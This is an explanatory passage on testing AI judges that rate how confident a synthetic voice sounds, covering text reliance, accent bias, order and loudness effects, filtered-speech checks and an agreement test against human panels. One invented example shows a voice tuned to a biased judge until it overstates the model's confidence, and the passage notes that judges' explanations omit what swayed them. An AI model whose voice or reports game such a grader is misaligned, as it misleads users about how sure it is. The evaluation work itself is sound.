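Suppose a tester uses an AI judge to estimate how sure a voice sounds, then scores how well that estimate matches the model's confidence by subtracting the gap between them from 1, as in the previous section.

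An AI judge that relies only on the words gives the same rating however they are spoken, so it would score a misleading voice as harmless. This failure is common. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that audio models relied on the words and tended to answer "neutral" whatever the tone, and *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) describes the same reliance on text when the words contradict the voice.

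A judge that follows a stereotype might take every final rise for doubt, even in dialects where ordinary statements rise. It would mark down a voice with that accent even if listeners heard it correctly. The invented figures below show both errors, and what happens if a developer then makes the second voice firmer to satisfy the judge:

| Case | Model confidence | Listeners hear | Judge reports | Real match | Match according to judge |
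|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm voice, judge follows the words | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Voice with final rises, judge follows a stereotype | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The same voice after the developer makes it firmer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the judge rates as a perfect match a voice that now overstates the model's confidence by 0.20. So a biased judge can make a voice misleading as well as score it unfairly, especially if developers train the voice on the judge's ratings.

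Some errors also fit neither pattern. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could hear pain in sentences with neutral wording, and all of them performed at chance. Most models almost always answered "no pain", but gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the recordings that contained none.

### Checking a judge before using it

Paired comparison is an easy way to reject bad judges. The tester plays the judge a firm and a doubtful recording of the same words and asks which speaker sounds surer. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) show what else this check needs. They gave five judges 5,175 pairs of recordings and asked, for example, which one stressed a given word or better matched a requested style.

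The judge SpeechJudge favoured the second recording so strongly that its accuracy changed by an average of 29 percentage points depending on whether the right answer came first or second. The tester should therefore play each pair in both orders. The tester should also include some pairs with no real difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 82% of pairs correctly when only one recording had the requested stress, but recognised only 19% of ties, where neither did. People scored 95% and 76% respectively.

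An audio model that can compare two deliveries of the same answer may still fail to compare the tone of two different answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged style correctly in 84% of pairs with the same transcript but 37% of pairs with different transcripts, while people scored about 85% in both conditions.

The recordings should also be equally loud. When Huo and colleagues raised the volume of a recording by 6 decibels and changed nothing else, five judges of speech quality preferred the louder version slightly more often than chance, as did human listeners. The judges' written explanations hardly ever mentioned the change that had affected the verdict, so reading them cannot replace controlling the sound.

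A judge that passes the paired test still has to rate one recording at a time, since that is where the Gemini models failed. The tester can mix firm and doubtful versions into a long series and compare the judge's average ratings with people's. If people rate the firm versions 0.85 and the doubtful ones 0.45, while the judge gives 0.62 and 0.58, it has picked up a tenth of the difference. (These figures are invented.)

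Another check is to muffle the words. Chen, Wei and colleagues did this by filtering out sound above 300 hertz, which keeps the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. Speech recognition software got 9% of characters wrong in the original English recordings and 91% in the filtered ones. If a judge's ratings of the filtered recordings agree with people's, the agreement must come from the delivery.

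Failing this check is harder to interpret. Qwen3-Omni almost never reported sarcasm when given muffled speech without a transcript, but it may have been unfamiliar with such speech. The filter also removes much of the breathiness and other detail that may make a voice sound warm. Invented words, like those in Goupil's experiments, would avoid both problems.

### Results for each language and accent

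Evidence on accents is mixed. Huo and colleagues found that their judges had no stable preference for any accent, but they used a limited set of English voices and were measuring speech quality. *VIBE* (2026) found that accents affected how audio models answered users, most of all when the models gave advice. The models most biased on one set of recordings also tended to be the most biased on another.

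An overall average can hide the effects of accent. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), accent made a clearer difference to the quality of replies when the researchers looked at each model separately. One model's replies to speakers with a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent. A tester should therefore report a judge's errors separately for each language and accent, including whether it rates voices as surer or less sure than people do. If a judge rates one accent 0.20 too low and another 0.20 too high, the two errors average to zero.

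Human panels can have accent biases too. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) found that listeners gave higher scores for voice and accent similarity to speakers who shared their accent, but didn't rate those speakers as more natural in recordings of real people. A panel that checks an AI judge should include people who share each accent and people who don't, because both may use the product.

### How much the human listeners agree

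In Miller and colleagues' audit, five people did the single-sentence task in the same format as the judges that heard one recording. They scored between 62% and 100%, and the lowest scorers weren't native English speakers. Gemini 3 Pro's 65% was just inside that range but far below the best listeners. On the longer conversations, five people scored between 88% and 92%, while the judges scored near 50%.

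A judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn this into a statistical test. They take three human ratings of each item, replace one with the AI's, and measure whether agreement on the panel falls. Let $R_h$ be the agreement among the three people and $R_m$ the agreement after the replacement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge passes if the data show with 95% confidence that

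$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

If agreement among the people is 0.6, the allowance is 0.04, so agreement must be above 0.56 when the panel includes the judge. About 100 items are often enough. An earlier version of the test, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the judge with each person in turn but requires the same people to rate every item.

Across text, images, video and audio, judges given the default prompt passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On the two speech datasets, the human raters barely agreed with one another, with agreement scores of only 0.01 and 0.05. A judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

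Raters can agree more closely about speech. Jeon and colleagues' six raters reached 0.67 on a similar scale when asked questions such as which recording was faster or which stressed a given word. A tester should therefore ask a specific question, such as how likely the speaker seems to think it is that the answer is right, and check that people agree on it before comparing a judge with them.

Passing the test shows that a judge can replace one typical rater, not a whole panel. Omar and colleagues also found that a judge that agrees with the majority can pass even if it disagrees with a minority. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three ratings of each recording from every group. This could reveal, for instance, that a judge agrees with native speakers, but not with other listeners, about which voices sound doubtful.

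Sometimes the tester needs to know that listeners disagree, as when some hear an "um" as doubt and others hear it as checking. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test for these cases, which also fails a judge for making the panel agree too much. A judge that gives every recording one typical rating would tend to fail, because its ratings would have to vary as those of a group of real listeners do.
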